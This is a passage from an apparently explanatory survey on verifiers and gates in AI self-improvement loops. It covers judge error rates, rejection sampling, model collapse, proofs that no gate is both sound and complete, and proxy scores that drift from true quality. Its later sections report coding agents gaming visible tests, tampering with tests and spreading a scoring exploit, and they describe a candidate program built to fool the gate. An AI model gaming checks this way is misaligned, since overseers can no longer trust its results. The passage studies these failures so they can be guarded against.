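The verifier that approves everything is more accurate because most attempts are good, but its verdicts contain no information. The formula gives it 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The other verifier's strength is (78 × 8 − 2 × 12) / √(80 × 90 × 10 × 20) = 600/1,200, or 0.5.

Wang and Qi tested a language model judge on 80 recorded attempts by the airline agent, four at each of 20 tasks. They checked its verdicts against those of the τ²-bench program, which for 76 of the attempts only compared databases. The judge approved 4 of the 42 failed attempts and rejected 8 of the 38 successful ones, so its accuracy was 85% and its strength 0.70.

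All 12 errors came from three tasks, with the four wrong approvals on one and the eight wrong rejections on the other two. The 80 attempts therefore provide much less evidence than 80 separate tasks would, and the 95% interval for the judge's strength runs from 0.36 to 1.00. Some of the errors may also come from the reference, because Zhang and colleagues found airline tasks in τ²-bench on which the database comparison gives the same result for a correct run as for doing nothing.

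A verifier's strength doesn't show which kind of error it makes more often. Another verifier in the experiment, which compared the agent's actions with a reference solution, had a strength of 0.67, almost the same as the judge's. It wrongly approved 21% of failures and wrongly rejected 12% of successes, compared with 10% and 21% for the judge. With only 20 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Wang and Qi recommend setting a separate limit on wrong approvals where they are costly. Showing that a verifier wrongly approves at most 5% of failures takes about 59 separate failed tasks with no wrong approvals, as in the earlier calculation for thresholds.

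Strength also depends on the mix of good and bad cases. If the judge had the same two error rates on 100 proposed edits and only 10 were good, it would approve about 8 good edits and 9 bad ones. More than half of the commits would be false, and the judge's strength would fall from 0.70 to about 0.56. A team should therefore measure strength on a mix similar to the one its gate will receive.

### A judge that ignored half its instructions

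Wang and Qi also found a failing verifier in their own company's platform, which improves customers' agents. Before the platform fine-tunes a model, a language model judge scores the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to reward data from many different tasks and penalize data dominated by a few. With data from three tasks, the production judge returned 0.25 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task made up a third of the examples or 83%. The team had assumed that the judge worked because it always returned a score.

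Nine of the 37 gate configurations gave the same score at every level of imbalance. All nine used the production judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so this count alone doesn't implicate the model. Comparing models on identical inputs does implicate it, because the larger Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lowered their scores as the imbalance grew. The failure also depended on the data. With six tasks instead of three, Haiku's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance increased.

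Two inexpensive tests reveal such failures:

- **Delete the signal.** Remove every trace of the property that the judge is supposed to assess, and run both versions several times. If the scores don't change, the judge is ignoring the property. This took Wang and Qi 40 calls.
- **Check the settings.** For each technical setting that the gate relies on, send a request whose answer would differ if the setting had no effect. Three settings failed. For example, the company's gateway silently dropped the required output format.

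A team should repeat the deletion test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the request format. Wang and Qi fixed the problem by replacing the general instruction with a numerical rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge complied in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old wording. Since the input already contained this share as a number, a line of code could have applied the rule without a judge.

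### Do weaker verifiers choose worse changes?

Wang and Qi's experiment could not confirm that stronger verifiers choose better agents, though it seems obvious that they would. They randomly flipped the reference's verdicts to simulate verifiers of different strengths, then used each one to choose the best of the eight versions of the airline agent. Compared with a perfect verifier's choice, the average loss on new tasks was 0.3 percentage points at a strength of 0.6, 3.3 points at 0.2 and 6.7 points at zero. This trend could be chance (p = 0.23), and the retail tasks showed no trend.

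The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. The version that a perfect verifier would choose scored only 6.9 points higher than the average version, so even a random choice would lower the score only slightly. Wang and Qi estimate that a clear answer would need about 220 test tasks instead of 20. Random flips are also a mild form of error because they largely cancel out over many tasks. The real judge repeated its errors on the same tasks, so it could favor the wrong version more consistently than a simulated verifier of equal strength.

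Losses began to rise when verifier strength fell below 0.41 with 60 runs per version, 0.56 with 30 and 0.49 with 15, so the data don't support a universal minimum strength. Wang and Qi suggest that each platform decide how large a loss it can accept, measure losses at several strengths on a varied set of candidates, and set its own minimum. Until somebody has measured a verifier's strength, their rule requires a person to approve each change.

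### Verifiers that a model writes

Most tasks that people give an agent come without a verifier. Veritas has a coding agent write one from the task description and the initial files, before there are any attempts to test it on. The coding agent gets a list of the evidence that will be available to the verifier, a library of rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine short principles for writing checks.

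Veritas tells the agent to rely on the final state of the environment wherever possible and to use the record of the attempt only for what the state can't show. An agent can write that it has canceled a booking without doing so, but the database will show whether the booking still exists. On one task, an ordinary coding agent's verifier accepted a run with no recorded identity check because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, but the Veritas verifier rejected it.

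Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which, like strength, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They counted a missing verdict as an error. When every system used the same language model, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, and the best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the scores were 0.47 and 0.39. But with GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

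The generated verifiers were usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, whereas official verifiers more often accept wrong solutions. A strict verifier makes false commits less likely, but a gate that rejects more than half of correct work would miss many improvements. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their verifiers inside a loop that improves an agent.

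The researchers used a gated loop to improve Veritas itself. In each of 32 rounds, they or a model proposed one edit. A simple program first rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, for example by naming one. The gate then compared Veritas's verdicts with the official ones on validation tasks, under rules that became stricter over time.

| Rounds | Proposer | Main requirement | Edits kept |
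|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A model | Higher average agreement, with no benchmark worse | 2 |
| 12–25 | Researchers | A gain on one benchmark larger than its usual noise, confirmed by another run | 2 |
| 26–32 | Researchers, except for one round | A significant gain at the 5% level, confirmed by another run | 0 |

The two edits from the first phase added principles for writing checks, one of which is that the agent should make each comparison as loose as it can while still separating right from wrong. The other two edits affect only benchmarks outside the main results. The loop's whole contribution to the main results therefore passed under the weakest rule, with no significance test or second run, and may be partly due to luck. The researchers designed the rest, including the list of evidence, which they settled on after the loop had ended.

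The τ²-bench score also comes from tasks the researchers used during development. They added Terminal-Bench only after fixing the design, so its lower score is better evidence of how Veritas would do on new tasks.

### Testing a checker on broken cases

A checker that never finds a fault may be unable to detect one. Soni therefore requires every check to come with deliberately broken versions of the system, which the checker must reject, and calls this giving the checker "teeth".

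One of Soni's checks covers the rules for accepting a self-improvement. For example, a candidate must show a strict gain in verified correctness, and the improver must not be able to edit the criteria. The checker went through all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate. It also caught all five broken models, each of which violated one rule. Another check covers how the system authorizes actions, using a model with 291 possible states. When Soni altered this model so that an action could skip authorization, the checker found a four-step sequence in which one did.

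Soni also ran the gate with a real model, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that raised only the model's stated confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. Soni acknowledges that all of this evidence comes from one author testing their own system. The checks also cover small models of the system's logic and leave out its learned parts, such as the component that scores risk.

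A verifier that rejected everything would pass every test made from broken cases, so Zhang and colleagues also include correct solutions that the verifier must accept. These differ harmlessly from the reference, for example by making an extra database lookup. On two of their benchmarks, they delete one check at a time from the official verifier and confirm that at least one test case exposes each deletion.

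The team behind the spreadsheet agent could do the same with a private collection of good and bad edits, which the proposer should never see. Some bad edits might delete a safety instruction, or raise the score by skipping difficult files. If the verifier rejected all of 59 independently chosen bad edits, that would again support a 5% limit on wrong approvals for edits of that kind. New kinds of bad edit would need new test cases.

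## What do verifier errors cost when a system learns from what it accepts?

A gate on a prompt edit accepts or rejects the whole edit. When a model trains on its own approved answers, the gate makes thousands of smaller decisions, and each wrong answer it approves becomes a training example for the next version. Wrong entries in a store of facts or rules cause the same problem if later entries build on them. Here, a false acceptance is a wrong item that the gate keeps, and a false rejection is a correct item that it discards.

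### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling means generating many outputs and keeping only those that pass a check. Developers combine it with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a training set.
2. A verifier scores the answers, and the gate discards those below a threshold.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining answers.
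4. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The gate keeps 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so filtering raises the share of right answers from 20% to 69%. Like the share of false commits, this share depends on the base rate as well as on how often the verifier is wrong.

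A second round may improve accuracy much less. If the new model gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as its training data, it is right 69% of the time. But its remaining mistakes are the kind the verifier has already accepted. If the verifier repeats its verdicts, it will accept everything, and the share of right answers will stay at 69%. The retrained model is also a new version of the system, so it needs a paired test before it replaces the incumbent.

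### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much filtering can teach a model. If model f writes the answers, model g judges them, and J is the average quality of a set of answers, such as the share that are right, then the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f's answers).

In the example, the gap is 49 percentage points. Training on the filtered answers should improve the model by about that much, minus whatever it fails to learn from them. When f and g are the same model, the gap limits how far the model can improve by judging its own work. The answers must also vary, because filtering can't help a model that always gives the same answer.

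Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from open models of many sizes and filtered them by each model's own verdicts. On math problems, filtering did not improve the accuracy of small models such as Llama-2 7B with almost any method of judging. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, although a short program can check a finished grid.

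On grade-school math, the gap also shrank to close to zero after two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to give a right answer in a few tries, but less likely to find one in many tries. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare right answers, so training made those answers rarer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit in logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model could teach itself to get better at puzzles with two or three people, but without an answer key it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight.

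On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. They suggested that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. With more training, the gap usually closed. A gap near zero can therefore mean that a model has seen a fact too rarely to recognize or produce it, or often enough to do both.

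They then replaced the answers with new ones and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A gate that relies on a model's memory could therefore accept an outdated fact.

### Can verification prevent model collapse?

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated data and inherit the errors of earlier versions. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested whether filtering prevents it. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, numbers that a conventional program can check exactly. The model was right 20% of the time. Its 50 top-ranked answers included a correct one 60% of the time, but the answer it ranked first was right only 19% of the time.

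A model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original amount of data, did worse than the model that generated the answers. Training only on the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

Feng and colleagues also derived how good the verifier must be in a simplified case. Let φ be the chance that it keeps a correctly labeled example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrongly labeled one. Training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

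p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

When the generator's error rate is p*, the gate keeps equal numbers of right and wrong labels. The new model becomes perfectly accurate if the error rate is below p*, because most of the kept labels are then right, and learns the opposite of the truth if it is above. With φ = 90% and ψ = 10%, p* is 90%, so even a generator that is wrong 85% of the time would lead to a perfectly accurate model.

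The proof assumes two possible labels, a simple linear classifier, unlimited data, and a separate random decision about each example. If a verifier always accepts one kind of mistake, such as a wrong formula for merged cells, a majority of right answers elsewhere may not correct it. The threshold also doesn't carry over exactly to other tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model overtook the old one at a p* of about 0.65, although the old one's error rate was about 0.8. At that point, only about a third of the accepted answers were right.

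A model that generates better answers isn't always a better judge of them. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and different verifiers chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the new articles in the data, so the result does not show that a model can improve by self-selection alone.

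*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated filtering and retraining pulls a model toward the verifier's own estimate. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same value.

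A model that draws handwritten digits improved at first and then plateaued. It started with 500 real images and was retrained 40 times on the best 10% of the images it generated. With a strong verifier, it came close to the quality of a model trained on 60,000 real images, but with weak verifiers it plateaued early or got worse. The verifier also rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of digit that were hard to generate.

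Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a verifier that accepts an answer if its error is at most δ. Each generated answer combines the model's systematic error with random noise. If the noise is large compared with both δ and the systematic error, many accepted answers are ones where the noise canceled the model's mistake, and training on these can correct the model. If the noise is small, the verifier mostly accepts answers the model already gets right. Stricter checks also leave fewer training examples. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold first reduced the error and then increased it. These results are for linear regression, but they give a reason to compare models retrained at several thresholds instead of assuming the strictest is best.

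### A gate that checks whether a game launches

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* by changing only the verifier in the loop.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to turn a one-paragraph description into a complete project for the Godot game engine. They first trained it on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates for each of the 111 descriptions. The gate launched every candidate without a display and accepted those that started and exited with no errors in reading the code or loading files. The researchers kept at most two accepted candidates per description, added them to the reference projects, and retrained from the original base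 model. They tested the model on 25 tasks from four other families, such as puzzle and horror games.

| Model | Accepted projects added | Clean launches on held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 0 | 8.8% |
| After round 1 | 67 | 13.6% |
| After round 2 | 123 | 30.9% |
| After round 3 | 186 | 42.2% |
| One round with a lenient check | 67 | 8.6% |

The lenient check opened each project but ignored errors in its code. It accepted 887 of the first 888 candidates, of which only 73 passed the strict check. Of the 67 projects added to training under the lenient check, 54 were broken, and the gain disappeared. Adding 67 copies of reference projects instead lowered the rate to 5.6%, so the gain did not come simply from having more examples.

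A project can launch cleanly without being a good game. A trivial project with a few moving objects launched every time, but a separate judge found that it met none of the 25 descriptions. After training, the number of projects per 100 candidates that both launched and followed the description rose from 5.0 to 14.4. But the number that launched, which is what the gate checked, rose faster, so the share of launching projects that followed the description apparently fell from about 57% to 34%.

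The training also seems to have made existing abilities easier to use, with no clear sign of new ones. On four tasks, the starting model failed all 32 attempts, but with 512 more attempts it succeeded at least three times on each. It needed 25 to 35 attempts to match the final model's chance of success on a single attempt.

### The price of a false acceptance

Zhou and colleagues then measured the effect of errors more precisely on APPS, a collection of programming problems with hidden tests. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,300 programs it had written and varied the share that passed every test. The table compares the gain on 470 new problems with the gain expected if it were exactly proportional to that share.

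| Share of accepted programs that were correct | Gain (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.46 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The model improved even when three-quarters of the programs were wrong, perhaps because wrong programs fail in many different ways while correct ones have more in common. The results show no sharp threshold like the one in Feng and colleagues' theory. Some wrong programs are also useful. In a separate comparison, training only on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, added 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 for fully correct programs.

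False rejections do much less harm than false acceptances, which put wrong programs into the training data. With the number of accepted programs held constant, hiding three-quarters of the correct programs for every problem changed the result by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered the result by 1.58 points. A false rejection removes only one of several correct programs, and another can take its place.

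The experiment made such replacements possible by drawing 48 candidates per problem and keeping the number of accepted programs for each problem the same. In an ordinary loop, a problem may have only one correct candidate. If the gate wrongly rejects three-quarters of correct programs at random, a problem with eight correct programs has a 10% chance of losing them all, while a problem with one has a 75% chance. Hard problems therefore drop out first, even though the gate isn't biased against them. A gate that was more likely to reject unusual solutions would do more damage, as with the handwritten digits.

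False rejections matter more when the gate also accepts wrong answers. In the first example, the gate kept 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones. If it wrongly rejected three-quarters of those 180, only 45 would remain, and right answers would fall from 69% to 36% of what it kept. A developer could generate more answers to restore the number of right ones, but the number of wrong ones would grow at the same rate.

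Generating more candidates helps only if the gate is accurate. When the gate required every test to pass, drawing 32 candidates per problem instead of eight added 1.62 points. When the gate accepted partly correct programs, the gain was 0.31 points, which could be chance. The strict gate with eight candidates also scored higher than the looser one with 32. However, a strict gate requires generating more candidates for each one it accepts. The first round of the game experiment needed about 12 for each one that launched cleanly.

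The asymmetry can also reverse when the verdict is used as a reward instead of a filter. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question. A false rejection then pushes the model away from a correct program. By the end, 69.6% of the programs the model wrote in training were correct with an accurate verifier, compared with 62.9% when the verifier accepted a quarter of wrong programs and 60.8% when it rejected a quarter of correct ones. On new problems, the results were too uncertain to show which kind of error is worse.

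### Adding facts and rules

New facts are harder to check than programs because a model may have nothing to compare them with. In *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026), a model questioned itself about unfamiliar passages and checked the answers against what it already knew before training on them. Of 20 passages about real discoveries, 14 passed every question, and so did 13 of 19 passages with plausible false claims. Passages that failed partway still contributed some training data. A model can use its own knowledge to find contradictions, but not to confirm a discovery that is consistent with everything it knows.

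Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, check new rules against documents instead. Their system builds a table of rare diseases and symptoms. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for finding regularities in such tables, proposes the rules, and a small language model checks them:

1. The method finds a pattern in the current table, for example that every disease with ataxia (poor coordination), cerebellar atrophy and tremor also causes slurred speech.
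2. The language model searches descriptions of diseases for a counterexample, which would be a disease with the first three symptoms but normal speech.
3. If it finds one, the system rejects the rule and adds the disease to the table, so the same pattern cannot appear again.
4. If it finds none, the system accepts the rule.
5. After each round, the model proposes new symptoms to add to the table.

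Keeping the counterexamples makes each rejection useful for all later proposals. But step 4 accepts a rule whenever the search finds no counterexample, so a model that searches badly will accept more rules. Abstaining would be safer when the search has covered only a few diseases. Starting from ten symptoms, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted 298 rules in 20 rounds. Only 43 used symptoms that the researchers could compare with expert annotations, and about one in six of those rules agreed with the annotations. Some of the errors arose because the annotations contain facts missing from the descriptions.

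False rejections can also do harm here. The model treats a symptom as absent if the description doesn't clearly support it. A disease whose description merely omits slurred speech can therefore become a false counterexample and block a true rule.

The system also uses accepted rules to skip questions that they seem to answer and to search for new symptoms. If a disease later contradicts a rule, the system rechecks the disease's symptoms and records the conflict, but it doesn't fully withdraw the rule. In a run with Llama 3.2 and 20 starting symptoms, the system recorded 132 contradictions and made no corrections.

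Yang and Lee also had GPT-4o-mini judge all 19,520 combinations of 122 diseases and 160 symptoms, which cost 38 cents. About 91% of the rules that followed from the completed table agreed with the annotations, but the rules covered only 36% of the reference rules. When there are few enough cases, it can be better to have a cheap model check them all than to ask it to find one exception.

A library of skills could use counterexamples in the same way. If the spreadsheet agent's procedure for removing duplicate rows deletes two different customers with the same name, every later version of the procedure should be tested on that spreadsheet. The library should also record which skills call the procedure, because they may have passed their own tests only by relying on its mistake.

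## Can changes that pass every check still make the system worse?

A better verifier makes fewer errors, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can judge every possible change without error. The paper also shows that a gate can be right every time by its own measure while the system gets steadily worse. This second problem matters more in practice, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured it.

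### No gate is right about every program

Moser and colleagues treat each version of an agent as a program with a true score, which may be impossible to calculate. The gate is also a program. It reads the incumbent and the candidate, and it must always stop and either approve or reject. Ideally it would have two properties:

- **Soundness:** every candidate it approves has a higher true score than the incumbent, so there are no false commits.
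- **Completeness:** it approves every candidate with a higher true score, so there are no missed improvements.

A very simple score is enough to show that no gate has both. A program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1, and it scores 0 if it prints anything else or never stops. The incumbent prints 0, so its score is 0. The candidate does the following:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and this candidate.
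2. If the gate approves, print 0.
3. If the gate rejects, print 1.

If the gate approves the candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate prints 1 and is better, so the gate is not complete. Since the gate always stops with one of these verdicts, it cannot be both sound and complete.

The candidate needs its own code for step 1, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists. The candidate's behavior doesn't change after the decision, because the gate always gives the same verdict on the same pair. The candidate therefore either always prints 0 or always prints 1, and the gate has misjudged it.

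The argument also applies to realistic scores, as long as they depend on what a program does and one possible behavior is better than another. A candidate for the spreadsheet agent could run the gate on itself, then work exactly like the incumbent if the gate approves it and like a better agent if the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues prove that finding a single improvement in a list, like judging every candidate, is also impossible in general, even if the search program can read the proposer's code. Suppose the first program on the list prints 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the incumbent. If the search picks the first program, that program prints 0 and is no improvement. If it picks another, it has picked a copy of the incumbent. If it reports that the list contains no improvement, it is wrong, because the first program then prints 1.

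Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and is wrong about any given candidate at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could run this gate on every possible sequence of tosses and calculate its chance of approving the candidate. With three tosses there are eight sequences, so if the gate approves on six of them, the chance is 75%. A gate that approves whenever this chance is at least 50% would always be right without using randomness, but the first proof rules out such a gate.

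Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past ones. The proofs do not cover a gate that consults a person, although people also make mistakes.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The result for single candidates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice proved that no program can always tell whether another program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the usual proof, which starts with a program that may or may not stop and constructs a second program that runs the first and then behaves well. The second program behaves well only if the first one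 stops, so a perfect test for good behavior would also show whether the first one stops, and Turing had shown that no program can always determine this. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) had already applied similar reasoning to AI alignment. Moser and colleagues add the result about searching and an account of which restrictions make guarantees possible again.

These theorems concern all possible programs. They imply that every gate misjudges at least one candidate, but not how often a real proposer would produce such a candidate. A gate could still judge all 300 proposals in a run correctly.

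A gate can also stay sound by giving up completeness and abstaining whenever it lacks a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, but it will then miss infinitely many improvements. A computer can list every provable improvement by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but it cannot list every true improvement, because showing that an incumbent scores 0 may require knowing that the incumbent never stops. If only finitely many true improvements lacked a proof, adding them to the list of provable ones would give a complete list, which is impossible.

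Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates a similar loss of safe changes for gates that rely on imperfect measurements. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart, and the gate must accept no more than one unsafe change on average over the whole run, even if every proposal is unsafe. By Scrivens's formula, the gate could accept at most about 18 of 1,000 safe changes, or 87 of 1,000,000. This assumes that the evidence about each proposal never becomes more informative, so longer tests would raise these limits.

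A gate that proves changes are safe avoids this limit. Scrivens's gate calculates how far a model's weights can move before its behavior could cross a safety boundary, and approves only smaller changes. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. However, the guarantee depended on an estimate of how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights.

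### Perfect decisions about a limited score

Guarantees are also possible if the gate tests only limited behavior. Suppose it tests at most ten proposals and runs each for at most 1,000 steps. Any program that hasn't finished by then scores 0, and the gate skips proposals that take too long to generate. It picks the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. This gate always stops, picks only candidates that improve the bounded score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the ten.

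The troublesome candidate no longer works because it has to run the gate inside itself. The gate may need 1,000 steps for each program it tests, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the bounded score, which is a proxy for the quality people want. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates in which the proxy score rises every time and the true score falls. Suppose the test program allows the spreadsheet agent one minute per file. The incumbent gets all six test files right but takes two minutes on each. Each of three edits then makes the agent faster on one file and wrong on another.

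| Version | Right within a minute | Right but too slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After edit 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After edit 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After edit 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate commits all three edits, and the agent ends up right on half as many files. The gate measures the proxy score without error, and nobody is trying to exploit it, so significance tests and error budgets would make no difference. The true score assumes that users don't mind waiting two minutes. If they needed every result within one minute, the last version would be the best.

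A longer time limit would reveal the decline. With three minutes per file, the scores would be 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a quick test for each update and an occasional test with a longer time limit. It is an open question how fast a system could decline if the proposer adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

### Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between visible and hidden test results on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents received a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in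 one query. A reference solution passed both sets of tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones, depending on the search method. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solution had more than 25,000. Models with higher general ability had smaller gaps.

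Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced it from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler.

In one run on the compiler task, selection made the result much worse. An early version passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected a later version that gamed the visible tests, passing 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. A gate with a strict significance test on the visible results would also have accepted the later version.

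Such deliberate gaming was rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show gaming. In *EvilGenie* (2025), 21% to 37% of results from three commercial coding agents on one set of problems were honest but wrong solutions, while at most about 4% involved tampering with the tests. Both kinds of failure lead to bad commits, but better tests are more likely to help with incomplete work than with a proposer that looks for flaws in the tests.

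Even if few candidates game the scoring, the exploit can spread when a search builds new candidates from its highest scorers. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five scoring programs used in such searches and found that three accepted candidates that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring candidates all used the same exploit.

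Results from newer models are more encouraging. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in choosing experiments, found no gaming in the official submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. But the researchers had designed the prompts and tasks to discourage gaming, and they relied on a model to flag suspicious submissions, which could have missed some. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of software security tasks, the success rates of eleven frontier agents differed by only 2.7 points on average between public and hidden tasks. Neither experiment repeatedly selected new versions of an agent by their visible scores, as a self-improvement loop does, so neither shows that such a loop would be safe.

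### When a proxy stops tracking quality

A proxy can be reliable for one kind of change and misleading for another. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of a document search system. Testing a version properly meant training a billion-parameter model for five hours, so they instead scored each version with a tiny model that took 20 minutes to train. The scores are the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the first 100 results.

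| What the search could change | Tiny model | Full model | Change in the full model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original system) | 52.3 | 85.8 | – |
| How the system assigns codes to documents | 61.5 | 87.4 | +1.6 |
| Code assignment and handling of duplicate codes | 64.4 | 90.6 | +4.8 |
| The training objective | 53.8 | 84.5 | −1.4 |
| Everything | 62.9 | 76.1 | −9.7 |

The 21 versions that changed only the document codes and the handling of duplicates ranked similarly on the tiny and full models, with a correlation of 0.90. But all five versions that changed the training objective improved the tiny model and made the full model worse. Nian and colleagues suggest that better document codes can help both models, but a training objective that suits a tiny model may not suit a much larger one.

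Lu argues that evidence for a new version should include a separately justified allowance for the mismatch between the test and actual use. The table shows why a single allowance may not work. Rejecting the last change, which gained about 10.5 points with the tiny model, would require an allowance at least that large. That allowance would also reject the first change, which gained about 9 points with the tiny model and did help the full one.

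A proxy can also become misleading as a run goes on. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve the training of a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds. An internal test guided the work, and a public competition provided an external score.

| Round | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
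| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the internal score rose by 0.09, mostly because of better results on equation puzzles, while the external score barely moved. The system then began looking for changes that improved the external score even if they lowered the internal one. A gate based on the internal score would have rejected the round 4 result.

Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system, but people had set the rule that the external score takes priority, and the system could not change that rule. The result also comes from one run, and the last two external gains were only 0.01 each.

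A proxy can diverge further from what it stands for when nothing corrects it. *Janus* (2026) describes a search for brighter fluorescent proteins that relied on a model trained on proteins close to the natural one. As the search moved further from the natural protein, predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

A system's average score can rise while it loses the ability to solve some tasks, even when that score is the right proxy. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting versions, running each agent eight times on every task. The average success rate rose for eleven of the evolved agents, but all sixteen failed every attempt at one or more tasks that their starting versions had solved at least once. One agent's average rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of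 these losses must be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in eight has a 34% chance of failing eight times in a row.

### Changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

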